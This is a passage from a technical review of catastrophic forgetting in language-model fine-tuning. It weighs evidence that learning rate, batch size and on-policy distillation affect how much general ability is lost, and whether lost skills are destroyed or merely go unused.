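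The choice of training settings is a further difficulty, because a high learning rate can increase forgetting with any method. *RL's Razor* covers up to 80 combinations of settings for SFT, but its five learning rates for language models run only from 0.00001 to 0.00009, a far narrower range than the toy task's 0.000003 to 0.001. The SDFT experiments tried three rates, 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005. The table above reports only the model that did best on the new task, so it would leave out a setting that scored one point lower on that task but preserved ten points elsewhere.

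Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for each model size in their main comparison. They also trained on the model's old answers at a tenth of the usual rate for small models. This reduced forgetting, but even after ten passes through the data, the new-task score was lower than at the higher rate. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, though two rates are too few to settle it. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports that, in models that process images, forgetting varied greatly with the learning rate under SFT but stayed low under GRPO.

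The KL law gives the objection some support. If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model and not on the training method, then SFT with gentler settings should also protect old skills, provided the model can still learn the new one. Other researchers have since tested this with retuned SFT baselines and a controlled study of distillation.

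## The view that training settings decide how much is lost

This view mainly concerns the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update. Developers usually try several values of each and keep the model that scores best on the new task, regardless of how much general ability it loses.

### Smaller learning rates

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks that existing models did badly on. In MedCalc, a model calculates a clinical score from a patient's note. In ESCI, it decides whether a product is an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. The table shows the results of training on about 10,000 MedCalc examples with written reasoning.

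| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.47% | 54.59% | 62.02% | 33.37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.84% | 57.82% | 78.37% | 54.25% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.87% | 55.07% | 67.34% | 26.55% |
| **Average** | 53.39% | 55.83% | 69.24% | 38.05% |

On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31.2 points. Qwen2.5-3B still lost 5.1 points at the lower rate, more than twice the unpaired standard error on about 1,050 test questions. Lin and colleagues point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting used rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002.

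That average excludes MMLU, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports MMLU scores for a similar comparison, in which Qwen3-4B learned Galician, a language of north-western Spain. Ordinary SFT lowered its MMLU score by 10.4 points, while SFT at a small learning rate lowered it by only 0.4. But the small rate also taught it less Galician. In head-to-head comparisons with the original model, where 50% means no improvement, it scored 89.0% after ordinary SFT and 77.5% after SFT at the small rate, which is about 30% less improvement. The gap in Galician was much smaller for a second model, which scored 97.0% after ordinary SFT and 94.0% at the small rate. Its MMLU score fell by 4.2 points with ordinary SFT and rose by 0.4 with the small rate.

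It isn't obvious why small steps should cause less damage for the same gain. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, they wouldn't: any learning rate that works ends at the weights (2, 1), with the old answer wrong by the same amount. Lin and colleagues derive a bound in which step size does matter. Let $G$ be the improvement in the model's loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ the size of one step, measured by how far it shifts the model's output probabilities. Under their assumptions, the increase in loss on old text satisfies

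$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le k_1 G + k_2 G^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. A smaller learning rate shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was, so the theory allows for some forgetting that no learning rate can remove. The formula also only limits how bad the damage can get. The actual damage may be far smaller, and may not follow the limit as the rate changes.

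A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks as examples contain more *hard tokens*, those to which the model gives a low probability before training. For a fixed tolerance of forgetting, this step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens in an example, so examples with four times as many hard tokens would need steps half as large. This fits the results on ESCI, where a learning rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when the training answers contained only the label, with no reasoning.

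### Giving hard tokens less weight

If hard tokens cause much of the damage, training could count them less. Lin and colleagues do this with token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies the loss of each token by

$$w = \max\big(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token, and $\tau$ is the median of the examples' average losses in the batch. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token at $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.81, and a token at $p = 0.05$ gets the minimum of 0.01. With $\tau = 2$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.22. The weights are recalculated at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model gives it a higher probability. The method is sensitive to $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B's best MedCalc score at the higher rate was 21.7%, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ varied.

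At the higher learning rate, TALR raised average general ability from 38.05% to 50.18% and lowered the MedCalc average from 55.83% to 54.17%. Training at the lower rate without TALR kept far more general ability (69.24%), with a MedCalc score less than a point below TALR's at the higher rate. Adding TALR at the lower rate raised general ability by another 2.5 points but lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3 points. In the Galician experiment, TALR and a small learning rate gave almost the same results. Reweighting of this kind is also limited because a positive weight can change the size of a token's update but can't reverse its direction.

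LoRA seems to do poorly in the same experiments, averaging 18.1% on MedCalc at the lower learning rate. The comparison is unfair because LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues found.

### Varying the text and the learning rate separately

Lin and colleagues trained only on fixed text, so their results can't show whether on-policy text would have helped. Piskorz and colleagues varied three settings independently: whether the teacher or the student wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical reasoning, science questions and Countdown puzzles, after training a separate copy of the teacher on each task so that it had a specialised skill to pass on. They trained every student for 150 steps and ran each combination of settings with three random seeds.

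In the next table, each range covers both sources of text and both directions of KL.

| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean of seven other benchmarks | at most 1.3 pp | −11.2 to −14.0 pp |
| Share of weights that stayed almost the same | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |

The learning rate changed MMLU scores by ten points or more, while the source of the text changed them by a few points at most. With forward KL, the students scored between 71% and 73% on the new tasks at both rates and with both kinds of text, so the higher rate considerably reduced general ability with no gain on the new tasks. Reverse KL was less reliable, with new-task scores from 35% to 72%.

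Testing only two learning rates could miss a crossover between them, so Piskorz and colleagues also tried a range from 0.00001 to 0.00006 on Countdown. Students forgot more at higher rates, whether they learned from the teacher's text or their own. At the same rate, those that learned from the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less, the opposite of what the on-policy view predicts.

They then blended the two sources. For a mixing value $m$, they sampled each token with a probability proportional to

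$$p_S(v)^{(1+m)/2}\; p_T(v)^{(1-m)/2}$$

At $m = -1$ this gives the teacher's text and at $m = 1$ the student's, while values outside that range exaggerate the difference. The mixing value had little effect on forgetting. With forward KL it also had little effect on learning, since accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% at every value. With reverse KL, accuracy varied widely, and at the lower rate it was better on text that the student favoured.

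The two directions differ because only the forward-KL gradient is bounded. A model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The forward-KL gradient for a token's logit is $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The reverse-KL gradient contains $\log(p_S(v)/p_T(v))$, which can become very large if the student assigns a high probability to a token whose probability under the teacher is close to zero. A small change in the text can then produce a very different update.

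On-policy text did have some advantages. On a harder version of Countdown with four numbers instead of three, students that had learned from their own text were 10 to 15% more accurate, although this lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. In another test, the teacher had instructions to reason in Spanish. Most of the students began answering in Spanish, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly continued in English. Here, on-policy text preserved an existing behaviour that a benchmark average would not measure.

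The main result also held when Piskorz and colleagues stopped capping gradient size, and when they estimated the KL divergence from sampled tokens. It held on mathematics problems with longer answers (about 622 tokens, compared with 94 to 135 in the main tasks), but they ran each condition of this test only once. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from a teacher in its own model family. The teacher's text may therefore already resemble the student's own. Text from an unrelated model, like the GPT-4o answers in *RL's Razor*, could do more harm at the same learning rate.

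### Retuning the earlier comparisons

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the experiments behind the on-policy view and looked for better SFT settings. For tool use, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the data that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had released with SDFT. The last two columns of the table show the average score on the same six general tests as before, and the MMLU score alone.

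| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Six general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24% | 64.97% | 71.76% |
| SFT, harsher | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35% | 54.26% | 70.48% |
| SFT, gentler | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32% | 63.54% | 71.57% |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.35% | 64.39% | 71.57% |

The gentler SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the harsher one, a difference of one question out of 97. It scored about 9.3 points higher on the general tests, which put it within a point of SDFT. A developer who looked only at tool use would have chosen the harsher setting.

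The gentler run made smaller updates but more of them. Two passes through 4,046 examples take about 506 updates with its batches of 16, and 126 with the harsher run's batches of 64. The number of updates times the learning rate is 0.0051 for the gentler run and 0.0063 for the harsher one, so the total amount of updating was similar. Yet the harsher run lost 10.7 points and the gentler one 1.4, which suggests that the size of each update matters as well as the total. Joshi and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved overall, and found no noticeable difference between the settings that caused severe forgetting and those that didn't.

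Marek and colleagues found that small models needed proportionally more steps at a lower learning rate. Small batches also help with this drawback, because they provide more steps without more passes through the data. At learning rates below the point where forgetting became severe, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, and forgot no more. A third pass through the data at a low rate helped slightly, but new-task scores remained below those reached at higher rates.

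Joshi and colleagues next retuned four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen and colleagues. In each cell below, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the change in the average score on five other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
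| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Retuning the SFT settings removed between 81% and all of the loss. In the first row, it made SFT as good as reinforcement learning (GRPO). GRPO still gained more and lost less than retuned SFT with the 1B model on MMLU, and it gained more with the 8B model on IFEval. With the 1B model on IFEval, SFT gained 3 points more than GRPO but also lost 3.6 points more. Most of the gap that Chen and colleagues attributed to on-policy text therefore came from the SFT settings, but a smaller gap remains for the 1B model.

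Retuning can also protect earlier skills when a model learns several in sequence. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science and then on tool use, and first reproduced the loss of the earlier skill that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had found with SFT. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage alone, the model kept its science skill about as well as with SDFT.

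### Choosing settings for gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the settings that maximise the sum of two changes:

$$U = \big(\text{new}_{\text{after}} - \text{new}_{\text{before}}\big) + \big(\text{old}_{\text{after}} - \text{old}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

"New" is accuracy on the new task. "Old" is the average over nine kinds of general ability, including MMLU, mathematics, code and refusing harmful requests. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and chose between them using validation questions separate from the final test. The tool-use set was too small to split, so they used the same 97 questions to choose the settings and report the results.

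On the science questions, the two ways of choosing give the following results, in percentage points.

| Method | Chosen by | Gain on science | Loss on old tests | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | gain and retention | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| SFT | science score alone | 36.8 | 8.5 | 28.3 |
| SDFT | gain and retention | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| SDFT | science score alone | 38.3 | 6.4 | 31.9 |

Choosing SFT settings by the science score alone raises that score by 2.2 points but lowers the score on the old tests by another 7.1, so $U$ falls from 33.2 to 28.3. The same happens with SDFT, to a lesser degree. When both methods use the joint rule, their values of $U$ differ by 0.6, less than the variation between random seeds.

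The joint rule gives equal weight to a point on the new task and a point on the nine-part average, which is a value judgement. A fall of 9 points in one ability lowers the average by only 1 point. The SFT model selected for science under the joint rule lost 9 points on IFEval while gaining nearly 6 on code. A developer who depends on exact instruction-following should give IFEval more weight or limit how far its score can fall.

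Testing 21 settings on nine benchmarks takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that using just three of the benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as using all nine, on all three of their tasks. They also tried a search that starts in the middle of the range of learning rates, then moves down if the model has lost more than 2 points and up otherwise. The search needed only four runs per task. It found the best setting for science and tool use, but its result on the third task was 2.7 points of $U$ below the best.

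### Where self-distillation kept its lead

That third task was a set of questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. SFT gained 23.3 points on these questions and lost 9.9 on the old tests, even with jointly chosen settings. SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, no setting in their search let SFT gain more than 7.3 points on the bar questions, while SDFT gained 18.5. The pattern was the same in a 14-billion-parameter model, where SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, and SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

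SDFT was also less sensitive to the learning rate. On all three tasks, the range of learning rates between mild forgetting (a loss of 2 points) and severe forgetting (12 points) was wider for SDFT than for SFT. On tool use and the bar exam, SDFT also lost less than SFT when the rate was far too high. A developer who can't run a careful search may find this worth the extra computation. Joshi and colleagues report that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation as SFT. However, they tested twice as many configurations of SDFT, because they tried two speeds for updating its teacher at every combination of the other settings.

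Poor tuning also doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because the earlier researchers had tuned too. *RL's Razor* considered retention when comparing runs, and included a learning rate of 0.00001, at which the models of Piskorz and colleagues lost almost nothing. The complaint about selection therefore applies mainly to the SDFT experiments, which reported the model that did best on the new task. Even when Joshi and colleagues selected models the same way, they had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT paper reports, and they don't know why.

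No single learning rate is safe everywhere, either. A rate of 0.000005 severely damaged general ability in the MedCalc experiments, while twice that rate did little harm in the tool-use experiments. The models, training data and tests of general ability all differed, so developers have to measure retention for each new combination.

### Tokens that contradict a confident model

With their bound, Lin and colleagues attribute forgetting to hard tokens, which are those the model gives a low probability. A token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts nearly all of it on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a "confident conflict" and argue that it causes most of the forgetting. In their example, a model that would call an object a ball is trained to call it a truncated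 icosahedron.

*Entropy*, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If the training example's token has a probability of 0.05, entropy is lower when a single other token has the remaining 0.95 than when 19 other tokens have 0.05 each.

| | Confident conflict | Uncertain model |
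|---|---|---|
| Loss on the example's token | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gradient for that token's logit | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Gradient for each rival's logit | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| Overall size of the gradient | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| TALR weight with $\tau = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy-based weight | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The loss is the same whether the model confidently predicts a different token or is uncertain among many, provided the example's token has the same probability. But the update sharply weakens a confident prediction, which may be useful elsewhere, whereas under uncertainty it slightly weakens many predictions that were already weak. TALR can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the probability of the example's token.

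Diao and colleagues first tested the idea by ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks, but it also discarded training data and weakened learning of the new skill. Their full method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), instead multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum of $\ln 20$. They measured MMLU after training three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. This is ordinary off-policy distillation.

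| Model | MMLU before | After SFT | After TALR | After EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.1% | 76.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 70.2% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.1% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 79.0% |

Models trained with EAFT learned mathematics about as well as those trained with SFT, with average scores at most one point lower. They always lost less on MMLU, but in the two larger models EAFT prevented less than a third of the loss, and GLM4-9B still fell by 9.4 points. Confident conflicts are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the MMLU losses, unless EAFT's weights leave many of them in place. Models trained with TALR did no better on MMLU than those trained with SFT, and the 32B model did clearly worse, so TALR's benefits in the MedCalc experiments do not carry over to every task.

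Confident conflicts could still explain part of the learning rate's effect. A large step on such a token changes a strong prediction abruptly, before other examples can correct the side effects. The timing also fits this explanation, since the share of tokens with a probability below 0.05 dropped sharply during the first pass through the data in the MedCalc experiments, and Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training. These observations come from different models and tasks, so they are only suggestive.

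The same idea would explain why on-policy training tolerates a wider range of settings. A model rarely generates tokens to which it assigns very low probability, so its own text contains few confident conflicts, and large updates on that text should do less damage. Gentle settings and on-policy text would then be two ways of avoiding the same harmful updates. The distillation results of Piskorz and colleagues count against this explanation, because on-policy text gave no protection even at high learning rates. However, their teachers' text may also have contained few conflicts, because teacher and student came from the same model family.

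### An experiment that could decide

SDFT's lead on the bar exam could come from its on-policy text or from its teacher's full probabilities. Gold-conditioned distillation separates the two because it pairs the same kind of teacher with fixed text. However, Zhu and colleagues compared it with SFT and SDFT only at shared settings, without a full search for each method's best settings.

A decisive experiment would train a model of at least 7 billion parameters on the bar questions with all three methods, using the same direction of KL for both kinds of distillation and searching the full range of learning rates and batch sizes for each method. It would then compare how much the model forgets under each method at equal gains on the new task. If SDFT still causes less forgetting than gold-conditioned distillation at every level of gain, on-policy text protects old skills in a way that tuning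 these settings can't. If those two match and both beat SFT, the protection comes from the teacher's probabilities. If all three match, the existing search missed SFT settings that preserve old skills as well as distillation does, and the settings view is right even for the task where it now looks weakest.

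## The view that the old skills remain but are no longer used

A lower test score can mean that training destroyed an ability, or that the model still has it but no longer uses it. A different prompt or a little training might bring back an unused ability, but a developer would have to teach a destroyed one again, perhaps with a great deal of data. The early networks that quickly relearned what they had apparently forgotten had already suggested that an ability can remain without being used.

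### How a model can fail at something it can still do

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this explanation for language models in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). In their account, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt sets and then carries out that task. Fine-tuning skews the inference towards the tasks in the new data, but may leave the ability to perform the old ones intact. If $t$ runs over the possible tasks, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

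$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t)$$

Suppose a model treats 95% of mathematics questions as requests for written working and 5% as requests for a short reply. If it gets 90% right with working and 20% right without, its score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5%. Fine-tuning on short replies might cut the share it answers with working to 10%. The score would then fall to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, even though the model's accuracy with and without working is unchanged.

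Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan tested this idea by changing only the prompt. They made it look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, for example by translating it from English into another language. This recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, including the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Since they did not train the model further, those abilities must still have been in the weights.

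Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured something close to the two factors in the formula. They fine-tuned four reasoning models, which normally write a marked block of reasoning before each answer, on chemistry answers that had no such block. They tracked how often each model still wrote complete reasoning and how accurate it was when it did. In several settings, complete reasoning became much rarer but accuracy when it was present stayed high, as the formula predicts if only $p(t \mid x)$ changes. That accuracy may overstate the models' ability, because the questions on which a model still reasons could be the easier ones.

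Recovery through a prompt is strong evidence that an ability survived, provided the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. Recovery through further training is weaker evidence because the training may have taught the ability again, though this is less likely when the training is short and its data are unrelated to the test.

### Students trained on another model's chat answers

A 2026 study posted on an online forum used both kinds of test. The researchers trained students with LoRA on a teacher's answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a set of chat instructions. They tested each student on 200 questions each from MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 (500 problems taken from MATH) and a set of olympiad problems. Most students roughly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Scores on the two mathematics tests fell a lot for some student–teacher pairs and only a little for others.

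With 200 questions, the study could easily have missed a fall of 3 or 4 points on MMLU. Sampling error is less likely to explain the large losses in mathematics. The researchers point out that their MMLU test requires only a single-token answer, while the mathematics problems require long worked solutions. Within MATH-500, the losses were also larger on harder problems.

Qwen students got worse even after training on answers from two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This counts against one of the four explanations considered, that students copy the limited ability of a weaker teacher, because a stronger teacher should then do no harm. A line fitted across the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally able.

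The damage was only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's text was to the student, even though improbable text could do harm by pushing the student's weights in erratic directions. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less predictable, but did much less harm. This counts against a simple version of the hard-token explanation that Lin and colleagues gave for forgetting. It fits better with the "confident conflicts" of Diao and colleagues, because a model predicting an arbitrary number is uncertain rather than confident in a different one.

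A third possibility was that fine-tuning acts like random noise in the weights, which should harm the model in every context. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of the student's own answers and the teacher's. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, labelled the student's answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. The trained students did worse at mathematics only in mode B. Both modes used the same weights, so general noise can't explain the loss.

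However, this two-mode experiment does not show that an ordinary student keeps its old ability. The mode A examples are a form of replay, and they may have preserved an ability that training on the teacher's answers alone would have destroyed.

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for instance, usually set out mathematics with structured formatting, but stopped after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then briefly retrained the damaged students on chat answers they had written before the damage. Most students quickly returned to their original scores, even though these answers were not chosen for relevance to the mathematics tests.

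Prefilled openings gave similar evidence. The researchers began each answer with a passage the original student had written and let the damaged student continue. Such an opening may contain part of the solution, so they also gave the openings to Llama models for comparison. The damaged Qwen students improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests that the openings did more than supply useful steps.

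In another test, student models trained on answers they had written when told to talk like a pirate. They lost little except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of that style. The text was off-policy, since the students would not have written it under a normal prompt, but it contained their own reasoning. This suggests that the origin of the reasoning matters more than whether the text is strictly on-policy. Chen and colleagues' results complicate that conclusion, because their small models forgot a great deal after training on their own old answers.

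Some students did not recover fully. When the researchers sampled up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem from a damaged Qwen student, its gap to the original model narrowed but did not close. They repeated the retraining test on students trained by updating all their weights instead of only a LoRA adapter. The Qwen students recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama student remained partly impaired.

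### When a prompt fails and brief training works

A model may keep an ability even when no simple prompt recovers it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of the model's own correct mathematics solutions, each about eight times. The model then solved 95.4% of the test problems, about the same as before. Sheikh continued training the adapter on unrelated data for 20 updates at a high learning rate. Accuracy fell to 59.3% after training on everyday instructions and to 22.5% after training on puzzles with bare answers, even though Sheikh opened the model's reasoning block in every test.

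A comparison model trained once on each of 4,480 solutions lost nothing in either case. The table shows how much of the loss in the model trained on repeated solutions was recovered by each attempted repair.

| Attempted repair | After everyday instructions | After bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Wait" when the model stopped too early | 41% | 6.5% |
| Preventing it from stopping before its reasoning ended | 43% | −5% |
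| 20 updates on reasoned chat answers with almost no mathematics | 98% | 97% |

Five updates on new mathematics solutions also recovered 98% of the loss caused by training on everyday instructions. The first two repairs had failed, which by a criterion Sheikh set in advance meant that the model had lost the ability. The training results contradicted that conclusion. The chat answers could hardly have taught competition mathematics in 20 updates, so the model must have kept most of its skill and lost the habit of reasoning to the end.

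Worked examples in the prompt can also fail to bring out the old skills. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a series of classification tasks. The model's average score on four general tests fell by 4.5 points when the prompt contained no examples, and by 19.6 points when it contained five. On HellaSwag, the fine-tuned model scored 47.4% without examples and 24.2% with them, which is about chance. Fine-tuning had apparently damaged the model's ability to use examples more than the skills themselves.

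Jiang and colleagues still conclude that most forgetting comes from activating the wrong function. They base this on *function vectors*, which summarise the model's internal activity as it performs a task from examples. To build one, they find the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most influence the correct answer, then add up their average outputs. In their analysis, fine-tuning mainly changed which function an input activated. Some scores also recovered without any attempt at repair. During a series of writing tasks, one model's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value, then rose to 122% two tasks later.

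### The Goedel prover

The largest recovery involves tool use. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the prover on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model must choose a suitable function and supply its inputs. On single requests, the original Qwen model scored 89.4% and the fine-tuned prover scored 4.6%.

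Chung and colleagues then trained the prover on 100 records of Lean problems solved with a tool that searches Lean's library of theorems. None of the records used the benchmark's tools, such as weather services and databases, but the score on single requests rose to 83.8%, reversing 93% of the earlier drop. Larger sets of the same kind of record gave the following results.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Prover | 100 records | 1,000 records | 18,000 records |
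|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.4% | 4.6% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0% | 95.8% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 49.2% |

In longer conversations, unlike on single requests, the retrained prover regained little of its former score. Before retraining, it had done well on cases where no tool fitted, but only because it hardly ever called a tool. After retraining on 100 records, it called one in most of those cases. Chung and colleagues suggest that this happened because every training record included a tool call.

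They argue that specialisation suppressed tool use without destroying it. They reason that 18,000 records should have helped more than 100 if the prover had to learn tool use from scratch. But they adjusted the number of passes through the data to keep the total amount of training similar. The 100-record run made 128 passes, which comes to 50 updates in batches of 256. The comparison therefore shows that more varied records did not help, but it provides little evidence about how much training the prover needed.

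They also present the recovery as a transfer between formats, and state that the training data contained no function calls in JSON, a common notation for structured data. But the sample record in their appendix contains one, with the function's name and inputs in JSON. The transfer to unfamiliar tools is still impressive, but part of the required format was in the training data.

The evidence lacks a comparison with a model that had similar mathematical training but never learned to use tools. If that model also reached about 84% after training on the same 100 records, the prover's fast recovery would not be evidence that the prover had kept the ability. A model that already writes structured code might learn function calls quickly even if it had never used them before.

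### Whether facts survive as well

Tool calls and written reasoning are general procedures, so a few examples can restore a model's use of them across tasks. MMLU depends much more on separate facts. Training on one person's birthday can't reveal another's, so facts are a good test of what a model has kept.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a new model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 other invented people, its accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

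To test whether the facts remained, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original group and tested them on the other half. A copy taken after those 150 updates again got nearly 100% right. A copy taken at the end of the second task got 96%, compared with about 20% without retraining. The retraining set contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept almost all of them. It had lost the link between a question and the stored fact. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task prevented part of this disruption, raising final accuracy on the first task from 11% to 44%.

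Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tested whether a fine-tuned model could recover its original MMLU score. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions for ten passes and saved a copy after each. They then briefly trained every copy on web text resembling its pretraining data, choosing passages the model already found predictable so that they would teach it little. Most of the early copies had fallen below the original score, and the web text brought them back to about that level or above it. The late copies also improved but stayed clearly below the original. The fine-tuning therefore appears to have lowered scores first by changing the form of text the model was used to and later by causing a loss of knowledge.

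Experiments with small models suggest that a model may stop using a skill before it loses it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before 100 updates. Its internal activity still differed between coherent French and the same words in random order, and training on French again restored the language at once. After about 100 updates, this difference began to fade and the model relearned French much less readily.

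They attribute the two stages to different kinds of movement in the weights. Their training method, Adam, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$. Updates that keep pushing a weight in one direction move it a distance of about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. Updates in random directions partly cancel, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

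$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

In models trained on an artificial grammar, when the learning rate was ten times lower, old behaviour took about ten times as many updates to disappear and internal structure took about a hundred times as many.

If large models behave the same way, this would help explain why gentle training settings protect old skills. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many updates, steady learning covers the same distance as before, but random drift covers only about a third as much as before (0.1 × √10 = 0.32). The evidence for larger models is limited. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo, Lee and colleagues found the two stages only in some cases. Their main experiments also restricted a model to part of what it already knew rather than teaching it a new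 skill.

### What fast relearning leaves open

Many recovery tests retrain a model on the skill it seems to have lost. In one experiment in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning removed a model's ability to write stories with a plot twist, and reversing the training easily restored it. But a model can also learn a skill quickly because it has related abilities, just as a Spanish speaker can learn Italian quickly without having known it before. The model's internal activity in the same experiment is better evidence that the skill remained, because it kept nearly all its information about the stories when the learning rate was low.

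An average score that recovers can also hide lasting losses, but counting the answers that turn wrong can overstate them. As Harmon and colleagues acknowledge, that count can include knowledge that the model still has but fails to show. *CapTrack* (2026) tries to separate what a model has lost from what it fails to show by testing what it can do, what it does by default and how well it follows a required format. After post-training, the ability to do tasks fell moderately on average, while the largest changes were in robustness and default behaviour. Disuse therefore seems to account for much of the measured forgetting, but not all of it.

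If a specialised model's MMLU score has fallen, developers could briefly retrain a copy on the original model's chat answers and count how many lost correct answers return. Questions the model got wrong both before and after specialisation would serve as a control. If the copy recovers lost answers much more often than it gets control questions right, the specialised model probably still had much of the knowledge that seemed lost. The control is imperfect because questions a model once answered correctly are likely to be easier.

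## Whether an unchanged MMLU score shows that general ability survived

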